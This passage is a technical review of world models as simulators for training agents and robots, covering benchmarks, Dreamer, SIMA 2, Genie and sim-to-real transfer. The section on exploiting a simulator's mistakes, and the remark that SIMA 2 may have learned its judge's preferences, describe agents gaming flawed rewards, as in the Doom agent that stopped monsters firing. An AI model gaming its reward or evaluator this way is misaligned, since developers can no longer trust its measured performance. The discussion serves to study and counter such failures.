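| Experiment | Best score | Average of the eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Water levels in connected containers | 99 | 96 |
| Light reflecting off a mirror | 96 | 34 |
| Ice melting in water | 96 | 14 |
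| A ball in free fall | 35 | 27 |
| Two equal balls colliding | 26 | 15 |
| Ice with a stone inside melting in water | 15 | 3 |

The free-fall result is the most worrying for robot training. Every video passed the consistency check, which alone was worth at least 12 points, so the average physics score was at most about 17 out of 100. The balls stayed visible and fell, but at the wrong rate, so a robot that learned to catch a falling jar from these videos would close its hand at the wrong moment.

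The two ice experiments show how a model can get the right answer without the right rule. When plain ice melts, the water level stays the same. When the ice contains a stone, the level drops because the stone displaces less water once it sinks. A model that always kept the water level constant would pass the first experiment and fail the second. Seedance scored 95.6 on the first and 15.0 on the second, which is consistent with this behavior but doesn't prove it.

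The measurements seem fairly sound. When Gao and colleagues ran them on animations that obeyed physical laws, the average physics score was 97.5. Rankings of pairs of generated videos based on the measurements matched a person's 52% of the time, and two people matched each other only 57% of the time. The three-point gap between Seedance and MiniMax therefore doesn't mean much, but the failures on falling and colliding objects are too large to dismiss as noise.

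An overall score can hide failures like these. *PhyGround*, a benchmark by Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026), therefore reports a separate score for each of 13 physical laws, based on human ratings of videos generated from 250 prompts. A developer of warehouse robots could use the scores for solid objects and ignore those for optics.

The eight models that Gao and colleagues tested did not include Genie, so it is unknown how Genie 4 would perform. The tests also fix the whole experiment in advance, so they don't measure how a world responds when an agent changes its plan partway through.

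### Whether a generated world helps an agent

A more direct test is to let an agent use the world model and count how often it completes its task. Researchers call this *closed-loop* evaluation, because each action changes what the agent sees next, which affects its next action.

*World-in-World* (2025) tested a range of world models this way in four environments. Good visual quality didn't guarantee success, and how well the model followed the agent's actions mattered more. Further training on recordings of actions and their results helped more than switching to a better video generator. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites these results as a reason to doubt that a model is a better simulator if it has a better Fréchet video distance, a common measure of how closely generated videos resemble real ones.

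*WorldArena* (2026) found a similar split. The commercial video generators Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 scored highest on visual quality but did little better than other models on measures designed for robotics. The more attractive videos also tended to stray from the task, while models built for robots produced more coherent sequences of actions.

This is evidence against the idea that developers can get a good training simulator just by making video more realistic. It is less discouraging for world models in general, because there is a specific possible remedy. Robot developers can train the models on recordings of what their machines did and what happened next, although such recordings are much scarcer than ordinary video.

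*ProWorld* (2026) ran robot policies inside a generated world and compared their success rates with those on real robots. Across 12 combinations of policy and task, the correlation was 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlations for two other world models, Cosmos 3 Nano and Ctrl-World, were 0.67 and 0.33. Many of the tasks took more than half a minute, so the result wasn't limited to brief movements.

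The simulator was still too optimistic about bad policies. Before the researchers added recordings of failures to its training data, the best straight-line fit was:

simulated success = 0.76 × real success + 18.41

On this line, a policy that never succeeds on a real robot would succeed 18% of the time in the generated world. Adding the failures lowered the figure to about 11%. The original figure was probably too high because most robot recordings show tasks going well, so the model had few examples of failures, such as dropped jars, to learn from.

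Twelve combinations is a small sample, but the result is good evidence that a learned simulator can rank finished policies on familiar tasks. Training a new policy is a harder test of the simulator, because training steers the policy toward situations that the simulator scores highly, including those where the high score is wrong.

### Exploiting a simulator's mistakes

Suppose a robot compares 100 plans for stacking jars, each of which would actually work 50% of the time. The simulator's estimates are right on average, but they have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The best-looking plan will appear to work about 75% of the time. If the robot chooses that plan, it chooses the one whose success rate the simulator overestimates most, and comparing more plans would make the overestimate larger.

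Over millions of attempts, reinforcement learning can produce a policy that exploits a simulator's errors. If simulated jars pass through each other when they move fast enough, a policy that throws them at the shelf may earn more reward than one that places them carefully.

In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a generated version of the video game Doom. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the generated monsters from firing. In the most predictable version of the generated game, it survived about 2,100 time steps. In the actual game, it lasted fewer than 200, about as long as an agent that moved at random.

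Making the generated game more random reduced the problem, because no trick worked reliably. The agent's survival time fell to about 900 steps in the generated game but rose to about 1,100 in the actual game. Too much randomness made the results worse again, because the game became too hard to learn from.

Another remedy is to keep simulated runs, or *rollouts*, short. The training program starts from a recorded moment in a real shop, simulates a few seconds and starts again from a different recording. If one frame in 1,000 breaks the scene, about 79% of ten-second runs survive, compared with 6% of two-minute runs. Short rollouts suit a task such as gripping a jar, but they are less suitable when a mistake has delayed consequences, as when a badly placed bottom row brings down the stack an hour later.

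Developers can also subtract a penalty for uncertainty from the reward:

adjusted reward = r − λu

Here r is the predicted reward, u measures how uncertain the simulator is, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. One way to estimate u is to train several simulators separately and measure how much their predictions differ. Suppose throwing a jar has a predicted reward of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.3, while placing it has a predicted reward of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.05. With λ = 1, the adjusted rewards are 0.6 for throwing and 0.75 for placing, so the robot places the jar.

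The penalty fails if all the simulators make the same mistake. If none of their training videos showed a wet shelf, they might all predict that a jar will stay on one. Training several copies of a model as large as Genie would also be expensive. Generating several futures from one copy is cheaper, but the differences between them may reflect real chance, such as which way a jar rolls, rather than gaps in the model's knowledge.

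The most dependable remedy is to correct the simulator with real data. Developers run the policy on a real robot, record where the simulator's predictions were wrong, retrain the simulator on those recordings and then continue training the policy. If the robot has learned to throw jars, its first few throws in a real shop will provide the examples that the simulator lacked. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* argues that real validation requires this kind of sustained contact with the physical world, where things happen that nobody thought to model. Each round takes time on a real robot and can damage goods, so a learned simulator can reduce real-world practice but can't yet replace it.

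## What agents trained in simulated worlds have learned

An agent can learn something useful even from a simulator that makes mistakes. It is hard to tell from the labs' announcements how much agents have learned this way, because labs tend not to distinguish between three different results. Suppose an agent finds its way around a generated supermarket. If it learned to do this elsewhere, the generated supermarket was only a test. If it practised there and got better, it did train in a generated world, but it may have learned only that world's quirks. To show that the practice was useful, the developer has to test the agent outside the generated supermarket and compare it with a similar agent that never practised there.

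The distance between the practice and the test matters too, and it comes in rough grades:

- A *new level* has the same rules and a different layout, like another branch of the same supermarket.
- A *new game* has different objects, controls or rules but similar goals, like a hospital pharmacy whose shelves also need filling.
- A *new kind of task* calls for something the agent never practised, like settling a customer's complaint.

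### The training loop

The Dreamer agents learn mostly from sequences that their own world model generates. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the version used in DreamerV3, which works like this:

1. The agent acts in the real environment (which may be an ordinary video game), and the training program records its observations, actions and rewards.
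2. The program fits the world model to these recordings, so that it gets better at predicting the next latent state and the reward.
3. Starting from a recorded moment, the policy picks an action, the model predicts the result, the policy picks another action, and so on. This produces an imagined sequence.
4. The program estimates the *return* of the sequence, which is the total reward it should lead to.
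5. The program adjusts the policy so that actions with better returns than expected become more likely.
6. The improved policy goes back to the real environment, and the loop starts again. The new recordings also correct the model where its predictions were wrong.

DreamerV3 sets the discount factor γ to 0.997, so a reward loses half its value for every 231 steps of delay, or about 12 seconds in Minecraft. A diamond 20 minutes away is therefore worth almost nothing to the agent at the start of a game, so the agent also needs rewards for intermediate items, such as tools.

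DreamerV3 imagines only 16 steps at a time, which is less than a second of Minecraft, and most of these sequences end before the agent has earned anything. A second network, called the critic, estimates the reward still to come after the last imagined state. With n imagined steps and a critic's estimate of v, the return is roughly:

R ≈ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿv

Suppose two imagined sequences of 15 steps earn no reward, but one ends beside iron ore, where the critic's estimate is 2.0, and the other ends at the edge of a cliff, where it is 1.5. The discounted returns are about 1.91 and 1.43, so the program makes the actions that led to the ore more likely. In practice, Dreamer blends several such returns, calculated over different numbers of steps. The critic also learns from imagined sequences, so a mistake in the world model can distort both its estimates and the policy.

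### Early results in Doom and XLand

Ha and Schmidhuber went through the loop only once to train their Doom agent. The conference version of their paper, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), counts the task as solved if the agent survives for more than 750 time steps on average over 100 games. Their best agent averaged about 1,100 in the actual game.

The Doom model learned only from recordings of random play, which was enough because even a random player meets plenty of fireballs. A random player in Minecraft would almost never make an iron pickaxe, so a model trained on its recordings couldn't learn what iron pickaxes do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the Doom result the strongest demonstration to date that a learned model can replace the environment while a policy trains, but Dreamer 4 is now arguably a stronger one.

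DeepMind's XLand is a hand-coded 3D environment that generates its own landscapes and games. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) used "generally capable" to describe agents that were competent at many XLand tasks and rarely failed completely. A later version of XLand added rules that an agent has to discover by experiment. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) introduced AdA, an agent that uses memory to adapt to a new game within a few attempts. AdA is good evidence that practice in many varied games can teach an agent to adapt, but not evidence about learned simulators, because ordinary code ran all of its games.

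### One algorithm, many separate agents

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports results for the DreamerV3 algorithm. DreamerV3 used the same settings on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games and simulated robots, and beat algorithms that experts had designed for particular kinds of task. On one set of 3D tasks, it did better after 100 million steps than two earlier algorithms did after a billion.

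In Minecraft, DreamerV3 learned without recordings of human play, using up to 100 million steps of its own play, or about 58 days of game time. Each game took place in a new, randomly generated world, and the agent earned rewards for getting items in a sequence of 12 that ended with a diamond. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to get a diamond. Every DreamerV3 agent found at least one during training. Several other algorithms got as far as an iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond.

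The training also used only one graphics processor for nine days, whereas OpenAI's earlier agent, VPT, used 720 for nine days and relied on human recordings. However, Hafner and colleagues made blocks easier to break, because an agent that chooses its actions partly at random struggles to hold down a key. Finding a diamond at some point in 58 days of play is also much easier than finding one in most games.

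DreamerV3 is a general algorithm that produces specialized agents. The researchers trained a new network for each task, and the one that learned Minecraft can't play an Atari game. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) makes this criticism of earlier research on learning from world models, including an early Dreamer agent. Yang thinks that using a separate model for each task wastes the main benefit of learning from world models, because the same physical laws govern every task in the real world.

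An experiment in the paper suggests how a shared model might work. The researchers stopped different training signals from shaping the model and found that DreamerV3 depended mostly on learning to reconstruct its observations, and much less on predicting rewards. Any video provides observations, even one of people doing other tasks, so much of the learning could happen before anyone chooses a task.

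### Minecraft diamonds from recordings alone

Dreamer 4 trains without playing the real game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first trained the world model on 2,541 hours of recordings of paid players, with their mouse and keyboard actions. They then taught it to predict the players' actions and the rewards for 20 tasks, which gave them a policy that imitated people. Finally, they improved this policy by reinforcement learning on sequences generated by the world model. Training without the real game is closer to the situation of a robotics company, which can't put a half-trained robot to work in a shop.

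Dreamer 4 played 1,000 hour-long games, each in a new world. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. VPT, which had learned from about 270,000 hours of video, made sticks in 53% of its games and mostly got no further. An agent built on Google's Gemma 3 model, trained to imitate the recordings Dreamer 4 learned from, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games.

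The most informative comparison is between Dreamer 4's policy before and after the last stage of training, when it practiced in imagined sequences. This practice made the agent more successful and faster, and it helped most with the hardest items. The agent was tested in the actual game, so this is good evidence that training in a learned simulator can improve an agent outside it.

The result is still an advance, though the model learned from people playing the same game in which the agent was tested. The developers also gave the agent a fixed list of intermediate goals, so it didn't have to plan the route to a diamond. The 0.7% success rate is very low, although getting a diamond takes a long series of steps.

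The world model also learned to predict the effects of actions in parts of the game where it had only video to learn from. The researchers gave it videos of the whole game but records of the players' actions only for the main region. In the other two regions, which look very different, its predictions were 76% to 80% as accurate as those of a model that had all the records. This suggests that world models could learn a lot from internet videos, which rarely show what buttons someone pressed. But the experiment measured only the accuracy of the predicted images. Nobody trained an agent in those regions to see whether the predictions were good enough to learn from.

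### SIMA 2 in familiar and unfamiliar games

SIMA 2 is a Gemini model that Google DeepMind trained to play 3D games as a person does, by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. According to *SIMA 2* (2025), most of its training data came from recordings of people in seven commercial games and three research environments, none of them generated by Genie. The team then used reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program could check.

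In the ten training environments, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and nearly as often as people with experience of the games. The tests started from saved positions that the agent had not seen, so they were roughly like new levels. The agent was weaker at combat and gathering resources. Some tasks had time limits as short as three seconds, which put people at a slight disadvantage in the comparison.

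Two other games, Minecraft and ASKA, tested whether the skills would transfer further. SIMA 2 completed 26 of 50 Minecraft tasks at least some of the time, while SIMA 1 completed only two. In ASKA, a Viking survival game released in 2024, SIMA 1 could do little more than open the map or pick up a nearby object. SIMA 2's success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than SIMA 1's in both games. ASKA is the better test because Gemini's training data probably contained much more about Minecraft.

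Google DeepMind said at the launch of SIMA 2 that the agent could apply the concept of mining from one game to harvesting in another (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Julian Togelius of New York University called the agent an interesting result because earlier attempts to train systems to play several games had not succeeded. He was less sure what it meant for robots, saying that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games" (NYU Tandon, *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*).

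The team also tested people who had never played the two unfamiliar games. On their first attempts at a selection of the tasks, these beginners succeeded about 19% of the time in Minecraft and 32% in ASKA. The team took this to mean that SIMA 2 was approaching a beginner's level, but warned against reading too much into the comparison. One reason for caution is that people stopped being beginners after two or three tasks. Comparing the agent with their first attempts leaves out how quickly people learn, which is a large part of what makes their intelligence general.

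Without the game training, the Gemini models succeeded on only 3.2% to 7.0% of tasks in the training environments. The team concluded that large-scale training on text and images doesn't produce this kind of skill, and that developers must train it explicitly. That conclusion was fair in 2025 but now looks too strong, because GPT-6 Astra can control simulated robots without training on robot data.

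The game training also made the model worse at some other tasks. SIMA 2 scored 8% lower than the original Gemini model on a coding test, 15% lower on competition mathematics and 20% lower on graduate-level science questions. The paper describes this as a minor regression, which may be fair for a game-playing agent, but a 20% drop in science is a serious loss if the aim is AGI.

### Practising without human help

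In ASKA, the team also let SIMA 2 create its own training data. One Gemini model suggested tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 as a pass. SIMA 2 then trained on the scored attempts. This avoids having to design a separate reward for every task, because the judge can score any task that can be described in words.

SIMA 2 at first passed fewer than a quarter of the tasks on a fixed list. After several rounds of training, it passed all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played for hours. But the same judge provided both the rewards and the final scores, so SIMA 2 may partly have learned what that judge tends to give high scores.

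Another test depended less on the judge. The team let the task-setting model choose what to practise, then had a person direct the improved agent through a new game. The agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. This is good evidence that an agent can teach itself new skills in an unfamiliar game, though ASKA is a hand-written game.

### SIMA 2 in Genie 3

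The team first tested SIMA 2 in photorealistic worlds generated by Genie 3. They found that it could walk to places of interest, but gave examples instead of a success rate. The agent had learned its skills in other games, so this experiment tested it in generated worlds without training it there. *Remember to be Curious* (2026) reports a similar test of an agent trained to explore scans of real interiors. In 256 steps, that agent bumped into things only twice in one world generated by World Labs and three times in another.

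The team also ran a small training experiment. It divided a set of Genie 3 worlds into urban and natural ones and let SIMA 2 practise in the urban ones, with Gemini again judging the attempts. One task was to find a lollipop in a sweet shop. Scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most tasks in the natural worlds, such as walking to a red mushroom, although SIMA 2 had not practised there.

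This shows that an agent can improve by training in Genie 3 and that the improvement can carry over to different scenery, but not that the training helped outside Genie 3. An agent that had merely got used to how Genie 3 responds to key presses would also do better in the natural worlds. The tasks were mostly navigation, and the team didn't compare the agent with one that had spent the same extra time in ordinary games. The paper calls the experiment a "first preliminary working example".

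As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published follow-up, and no published result shows an agent learning in Genie 4 or an agent trained in Genie 3 doing better at anything outside it. Labs don't publish everything, so this isn't strong evidence that such training fails. But it means Google DeepMind's main argument for Genie as a step towards AGI rests on one preliminary experiment, in which the agent mostly walked around.

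Google DeepMind could run a better test with what it already has. It could give one copy of SIMA 2 extra practice in Genie, give another copy the same amount in ordinary games, and compare how well the two play ASKA.

### Simulated search engines and software

The evidence of useful transfer is better for agents trained on simulated computers. Alibaba's Qwen team trained agents in its language world model and tested them on separate benchmarks. In one experiment, the world model acted as a search engine for 1,000 fictional settings, such as a 2029 smartphone market full of phones that don't exist. The agent couldn't answer from memory, so it had to learn to search.

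WideSearch is a benchmark of 200 tasks that involve gathering information from the real web. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that the agent's score rose from 34.0 to 50.3 after training in simulation, while the same starting model reached 45.6 after training with a live search engine. This is the paper's only direct comparison between simulated and real training, so its general claim that simulation did better has direct support only for search. The comparison also covers only the first 60 training steps, and the live-search agent might have caught up later.

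The agent trained in the simulator went from opening 2.5 pages per task to opening 4, because the simulator was set up to leave part of the answer out of its search results. The agent trained with the live search engine dropped to 1.5 pages per task, because the short extracts in the results often contained enough information. Opening more pages helps on WideSearch, which rewards thoroughness. But a developer could also hide parts of a real search engine's results, so the experiment is better evidence for making practice harder than for learned simulators in particular.

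For agents that use software tools, the team told the simulator to add disturbances, such as failed requests and incomplete results. It compared this with the original model and with ordinary simulation:

| Benchmark | Before training | Ordinary simulation | Simulation with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool Decathlon | 32.4 | 31.5 | 36.1 |
| MCPMark | 21.5 | 24.6 | 33.8 |

The gains are large, especially on MCPMark, but the table includes no agent trained with real tools, so it can't show that simulated disturbances work better than real practice. The simulator's instructions also included the state the software should end up in, so part of the gain may have come from more accurate simulation rather than the disturbances.

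The quality of the simulator clearly mattered in another experiment. The team created 4,000 practice environments for OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent platform that it had left out of the simulator's training. Agents trained in the team's specialised simulator improved from 47.9 to 55.0 on one benchmark. When a general Qwen model served as the simulator instead, the score was 47.8.

Hand-written worlds can also work. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained search agents in fictional worlds generated from templates by a program, and the agents got better at searching for real information. The worlds had no facts in common with the tests, so the agents must have learned something about searching itself. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports gains of 7.8 and 9.8 points on two outside tests after an agent practised using tools in synthetic environments. If templates and code are enough, developers don't need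 a learned simulator for at least some office tasks, though physical scenes are much harder to write by hand.

The Qwen team trained a model to predict a computer's next response, one response at a time, without giving it practice at acting. In the team's most surprising result, this training improved the model's performance as an agent that had to use tools over many steps. Its score rose from 33.3 to 39.6 on a test of command-line work and from 62.3 to 71.3 on a test of calling software functions, a format absent from the prediction training.

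This may have worked partly because the agent got better at predicting what would happen. On the command-line tasks, the share of explicit predictions in its written reasoning that came true rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. In one case, it correctly predicted that a mail server would reject a message before the setting it was about to change could have any effect, so it changed a different setting instead.

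### How far the skills carried over

The table grades the main experiments by how far the test was from the training.

| Experiment | Training | Test | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and Schmidhuber | Learned model of Doom | The actual game | Same task |
| AdA | Many XLand games | Other XLand games | Between a new level and a new game |
| DreamerV3 | Minecraft and a learned model of it | New Minecraft worlds | New level |
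| Dreamer 4 | Learned model of Minecraft | New worlds in the actual game | New level |
| SIMA 2, main training | Ten games and research environments | Minecraft and ASKA | New game |
| SIMA 2, Genie 3 training | Generated cities | Generated natural scenes | New level |
| Qwen search agent | Fictional search results | Real web searches | New level |
| Qwen prediction training | Predicting a computer's responses | Using tools over many steps | Close to a new kind of task |

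The grades involve some judgement. For example, searching the real web could count as a new game because the information is different, but the agent uses the same tools in the same way. The last row doesn't count as a completely new kind of task because the model had learned to follow instructions and use tools before the prediction training.

Agents generalize most easily to new levels, and more varied practice helps. *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (2026) trained robot policies in different numbers of generated scenes, then tested them in 50 new simulated scenes. With one training scene, the policy succeeded 94.3% of the time in that scene and 53.2% of the time in the new ones. Training in 50 scenes lowered the success rate in the training scenes to 80.5% but raised it in the new scenes to 77.9%.

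The gains tend to shrink as tests differ more from the training. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) trained a language-model agent on families of generated puzzles with hidden rules. The agent's score rose by an average of 0.56 on fresh examples from those families and by 0.63 on new but similar families. It rose by only 0.24 on puzzles that required different kinds of decision, and by 0.16 on puzzles that limited how much the agent could experiment. The agent also improved on tests outside the puzzles, in tool use and travel planning.

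Training in one environment can also make an agent worse in others. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained language models in one environment at a time and tested them in others. The average gain was a little over three points, but an average can hide large losses. After one model trained in BabyAI, a simple grid world, its score in a simulated online shop fell from 28.6 to 10.3.

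### Which grade "general" requires

Zhu writes the goal of a generalist agent as a single quantity to maximise:

J(π) = the average, over environments e and tasks g, of Σ r_g(sₜ, aₜ)

Here π is the policy, and r_g(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ when the task is g. The formula resembles Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, but the developer chooses which environments and tasks to average over and how to weight them.

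An agent's average score can depend heavily on the mix of environments. Suppose an agent scores 0.9 in supermarkets and 0.1 everywhere else. Its average is 0.86 if supermarkets make up 95% of the environments, but 0.14 if they make up 5%. The XLand agents were "generally capable" in a similarly limited sense, because their average covered only XLand.

To count as general, an AI system must succeed at new kinds of task, not just new levels. Burnell and colleagues would test a system on ten different faculties, and Chollet's definition depends on tasks that the system's developers did not prepare it for. SIMA 2's results extended to a new game, and the Qwen prediction experiment came close to a new kind of task, but neither involved the range of work these definitions cover.

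The best counterargument is that, with enough variety in training, any new situation could be like a new level of a familiar game. If an agent practised in shops, hospitals, kitchens and building sites, a new workplace might differ from them only as much as one supermarket differs from another. Language models are an encouraging precedent, since they draw on an enormous range of text to answer questions that no one has asked before. The experiment with 50 training scenes also supports this argument.

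But the test scenes in that experiment came from the same generator as the training scenes. A generator can produce very varied scenes and still leave out something important, such as wet floors or people who get in the way. Testing agents only in that generator's worlds would never reveal the gap. A test of SIMA 2 outside Genie would therefore be more informative than tests in a hundred more generated worlds.

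Varied training also doesn't replace learning while acting in a new environment. People who tried ASKA needed only two or three tasks to get used to it, while SIMA 2 improved through repeated rounds of retraining. AdA adapted within a few attempts, but only to games made from XLand's building blocks.

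## Whether skills learned in simulation carry over to robots and cars

The last premise of the argument for world models is that skills learned in simulation carry over to the physical world. This is hardest to achieve with machines that can cause damage, such as robots and cars. When Google DeepMind launched Genie 4, it claimed that training and testing agents in more lifelike environments "brings us closer to their successful deployment in the physical world", as TechRadar reported. Experiments on physical robots give this claim some support, but most used simulators other than Genie 4, and few compared a robot that had practised in simulation with an equally well-trained one that hadn't.

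### The sim-to-real gap

One measure of the sim-to-real gap is a policy's success rate in simulation minus its success rate on the real machine. A policy that fills 90% of simulated shelves and 60% of real ones has a gap of 30 percentage points. The gap may arise because the simulator uses a wrong value, such as for the friction of glass, or omits something, such as slack in a motor or glare on a camera lens.

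Suppose a robot holds a jar between two fingers that press from opposite sides. Friction keeps the jar up if

2μN ≥ mg

Here N is the force of each finger, μ is the coefficient of friction, m is the jar's mass and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. To hold a half-kilogram jar with a μ of 0.5, each finger must press with at least 4.9 newtons. A policy trained only on such jars can learn to press with 6 newtons and never drop one. If condensation lowers μ to 0.3, each finger must press with about 8.2 newtons, so the robot drops the jar.

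The standard remedy is *domain randomisation*. The training program picks new values for friction, mass, lighting and colours at every attempt, and looks for the policy with the best average result:

J(π) = the average, over random settings ξ, of R(π, ξ)

R(π, ξ) is the total reward that policy π earns under the settings ξ. If the friction coefficient μ varies between 0.2 and 0.8, the robot has to press with more than 12 newtons every time or learn to notice a slip and tighten its grip. Pressing hard is easier, but it would crush a yoghurt carton, so too much variation can make a policy clumsy. A policy with memory can do better because it can judge from the first touch how slippery the jar is.

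In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained a policy to control a five-fingered hand entirely in a hand-coded simulator, for the equivalent of about 13,000 years. The range of the simulator's random settings widened whenever the policy coped with the current one. An ordinary algorithm worked out which faces to turn, and the network learned only how to handle the cube. The real hand solved 60% of moderately scrambled cubes and 20% of the hardest ones. A policy trained with ranges set by people managed about two turns or flips in a row on average, while the best policy trained with automatically widened ranges managed about 27. The best policy had also trained for much longer, so the added variation may not explain the whole difference.

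Developers can't apply this remedy directly to a learned simulator like Genie. They can ask for different lighting or a different shop, but the simulator has no friction setting to vary. Repeated runs of the same scene will differ somewhat, but nobody knows whether the differences cover the range found in real shops.

### Planning with V-JEPA 2-AC

A robot can use a world model without training in it. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta built one such model, V-JEPA 2-AC, the action-conditioned version of V-JEPA 2. The team kept the encoder, which had learned from a million hours of video, and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. To choose a movement, the program tries several hundred in the predictor, keeps those whose predicted results come closest to the goal picture, generates similar ones and repeats.

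The researchers tried this in two laboratories that had contributed nothing to the training data. They compared it with Octo, a policy that imitates demonstrations, and reported average success rates:

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

For the last two tasks, people also supplied pictures of the intermediate stages, which removed much of the long-term planning. The researchers had to try several camera positions before finding one that worked well. Each laboratory made ten attempts per task, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 80% and 15% is too large to be luck.

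This success came from real video and real robot recordings, not simulated practice. The comparison with Octo shows that the whole system works better than one imitation policy trained on more robot data. It doesn't isolate the benefit of prediction, because the two systems also differ in their encoders and in what they learned from video. A cleaner test would compare V-JEPA 2 with a policy that uses the same encoder and the same 62 hours of robot recordings but does no planning.

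The researchers also tested the same planning method with a version of Nvidia's Cosmos, which predicts video. It took about four minutes to plan each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, and never completed the pick-and-place tasks. This supports LeCun's view that a robot shouldn't spend its time generating pixels, at least when it has to plan during the task.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, recommends starting with a vast amount of public video, filtering it for useful motion and finishing with a small set of real robot recordings. V-JEPA 2-AC also fits this recipe, since Meta used roughly 16,000 hours of video for every hour of robot data. The paper argues that the variety of physical experience in the training data limits how well a system can generalise, and that only the internet has enough variety. It also claims that architecture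 can't raise this limit. None of the results discussed here establishes this, and the comparison with Cosmos suggests that architecture matters a good deal in practice.

### Testing robot policies in Veo

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team tried using generated video to test robots rather than train them. The team adapted Veo, Google's video generator, to take a robot's commands as input and show the same scene from several cameras. It also edited pictures of real scenes to add unfamiliar objects, new backgrounds or clutter, and ran the robots' control policies in the edited scenes.

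The team checked the predictions in more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots, with eight versions of a policy and five tasks. The simulator predicted which versions would do better, in both familiar and altered scenes, and which kinds of change would hurt performance most. This agrees with ProWorld's result on ranking policies and extends it to scenes that differ from the training data.

The team's main claim is about relative performance. A simulator can rank eight policies correctly and still be wrong about how often each one succeeds. A correct ranking is enough to choose the better of two policies, but not to decide whether that policy is safe to use in a shop.

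Veo also did not improve the robots' skills in this study, because the policies had already finished training. The simulator might reduce the number of real trials needed, but the paper shows that researchers still have to run many before trusting it.

### Training on generated experience

Nvidia's *DreamGen* (2025) is more direct evidence that generated video can teach a robot something. The researchers started with recordings of people remotely controlling a humanoid robot to pick up and place objects in one room, and then:

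1. adapted a video generator to the robot's appearance and movements
2. gave it a picture and a new instruction, such as pouring or folding, and had it generate a video of the robot doing that
3. used a second network to infer what commands would have produced the movements in the video
4. trained a policy on the videos and the inferred commands

They compared robots trained with and without the generated videos, which most other projects have not done. On real robots, the average success rate on new behaviours was about 11% without the videos and 43% with them. In unfamiliar rooms, the rate rose from zero to 28.5%. All of the gain came from adding generated data to a fixed set of real data. However, the generator had learned from a great deal of real video, so the robot benefited indirectly from recordings of other people and machines. Strictly speaking, the generator also wasn't a world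 model, because it received an instruction rather than an action.

Step 3 uses an *inverse dynamics model*, which predicts the action that connects one observation to the next. Zhu's joint prediction of the action and the next observation also splits into a video predictor and an inverse dynamics model:

P(a, o′ | history) = P(o′ | history) × P(a | history, o′)

The first factor predicts what the camera will see next, and the second gives the action a that would produce that view. A robot might predict a picture of its fingers closed around a jar and then work out the finger movements that would achieve this. World-action models, such as FLUX 3 Action, learn both parts together, so developers don't need a separate simulator and policy.

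DreamZero, which Nvidia introduced in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), is a 14-billion-parameter model built on a video generator. In tests on real robots, it did more than twice as well on new tasks and in new places as leading models that go straight from images and instructions to actions. Only 10 to 20 minutes of video of people or other robots, with no record of their commands, improved its performance on unfamiliar tasks by more than 42% in relative terms. FLUX 3 Action's lead over π0.5 on RoboLab is consistent with these results, though RoboLab is itself a simulator.

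DreamZero learned from recordings rather than by practising in an imagined world, and its ability to predict video seems to have helped it learn more from them. This supports the second premise, that predictive knowledge is useful for acting, more than it supports the claim that agents should train inside learned simulators.

*Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* probably reports the best result on a physical robot for reinforcement learning in generated scenes. Practice in those scenes raised the policy's success rate on a real robot from 21.7% to 75%. But the generator supplied only the layouts and objects, while a conventional physics engine calculated how things moved. The experiment also didn't include a copy of the policy given the same amount of extra practice on real robots, so it shows that simulated practice helps but not how it compares with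 real practice.

### Waymo's generated roads

Learned simulators suit self-driving cars better than they suit robot hands, because driving involves little contact. Driving requires predicting where other vehicles will be, but rarely how a surface will feel. Waymo adopted Genie 3 in February 2026 to build a specialised model for simulating driving, according to The Free Press Journal.

Waymo's announcement, *The Waymo World Model* (2026), describes a model that generates both camera images and data for lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Engineers can change the car's actions, the layout of the road and other vehicles, or the weather and time of day. For example, they can take a recorded drive in which the car gave way and simulate what would have happened if it had gone ahead. Simulators that reconstruct a scene from recordings can fail when the new route differs too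 much from the original, because no camera filmed the view from the new route.

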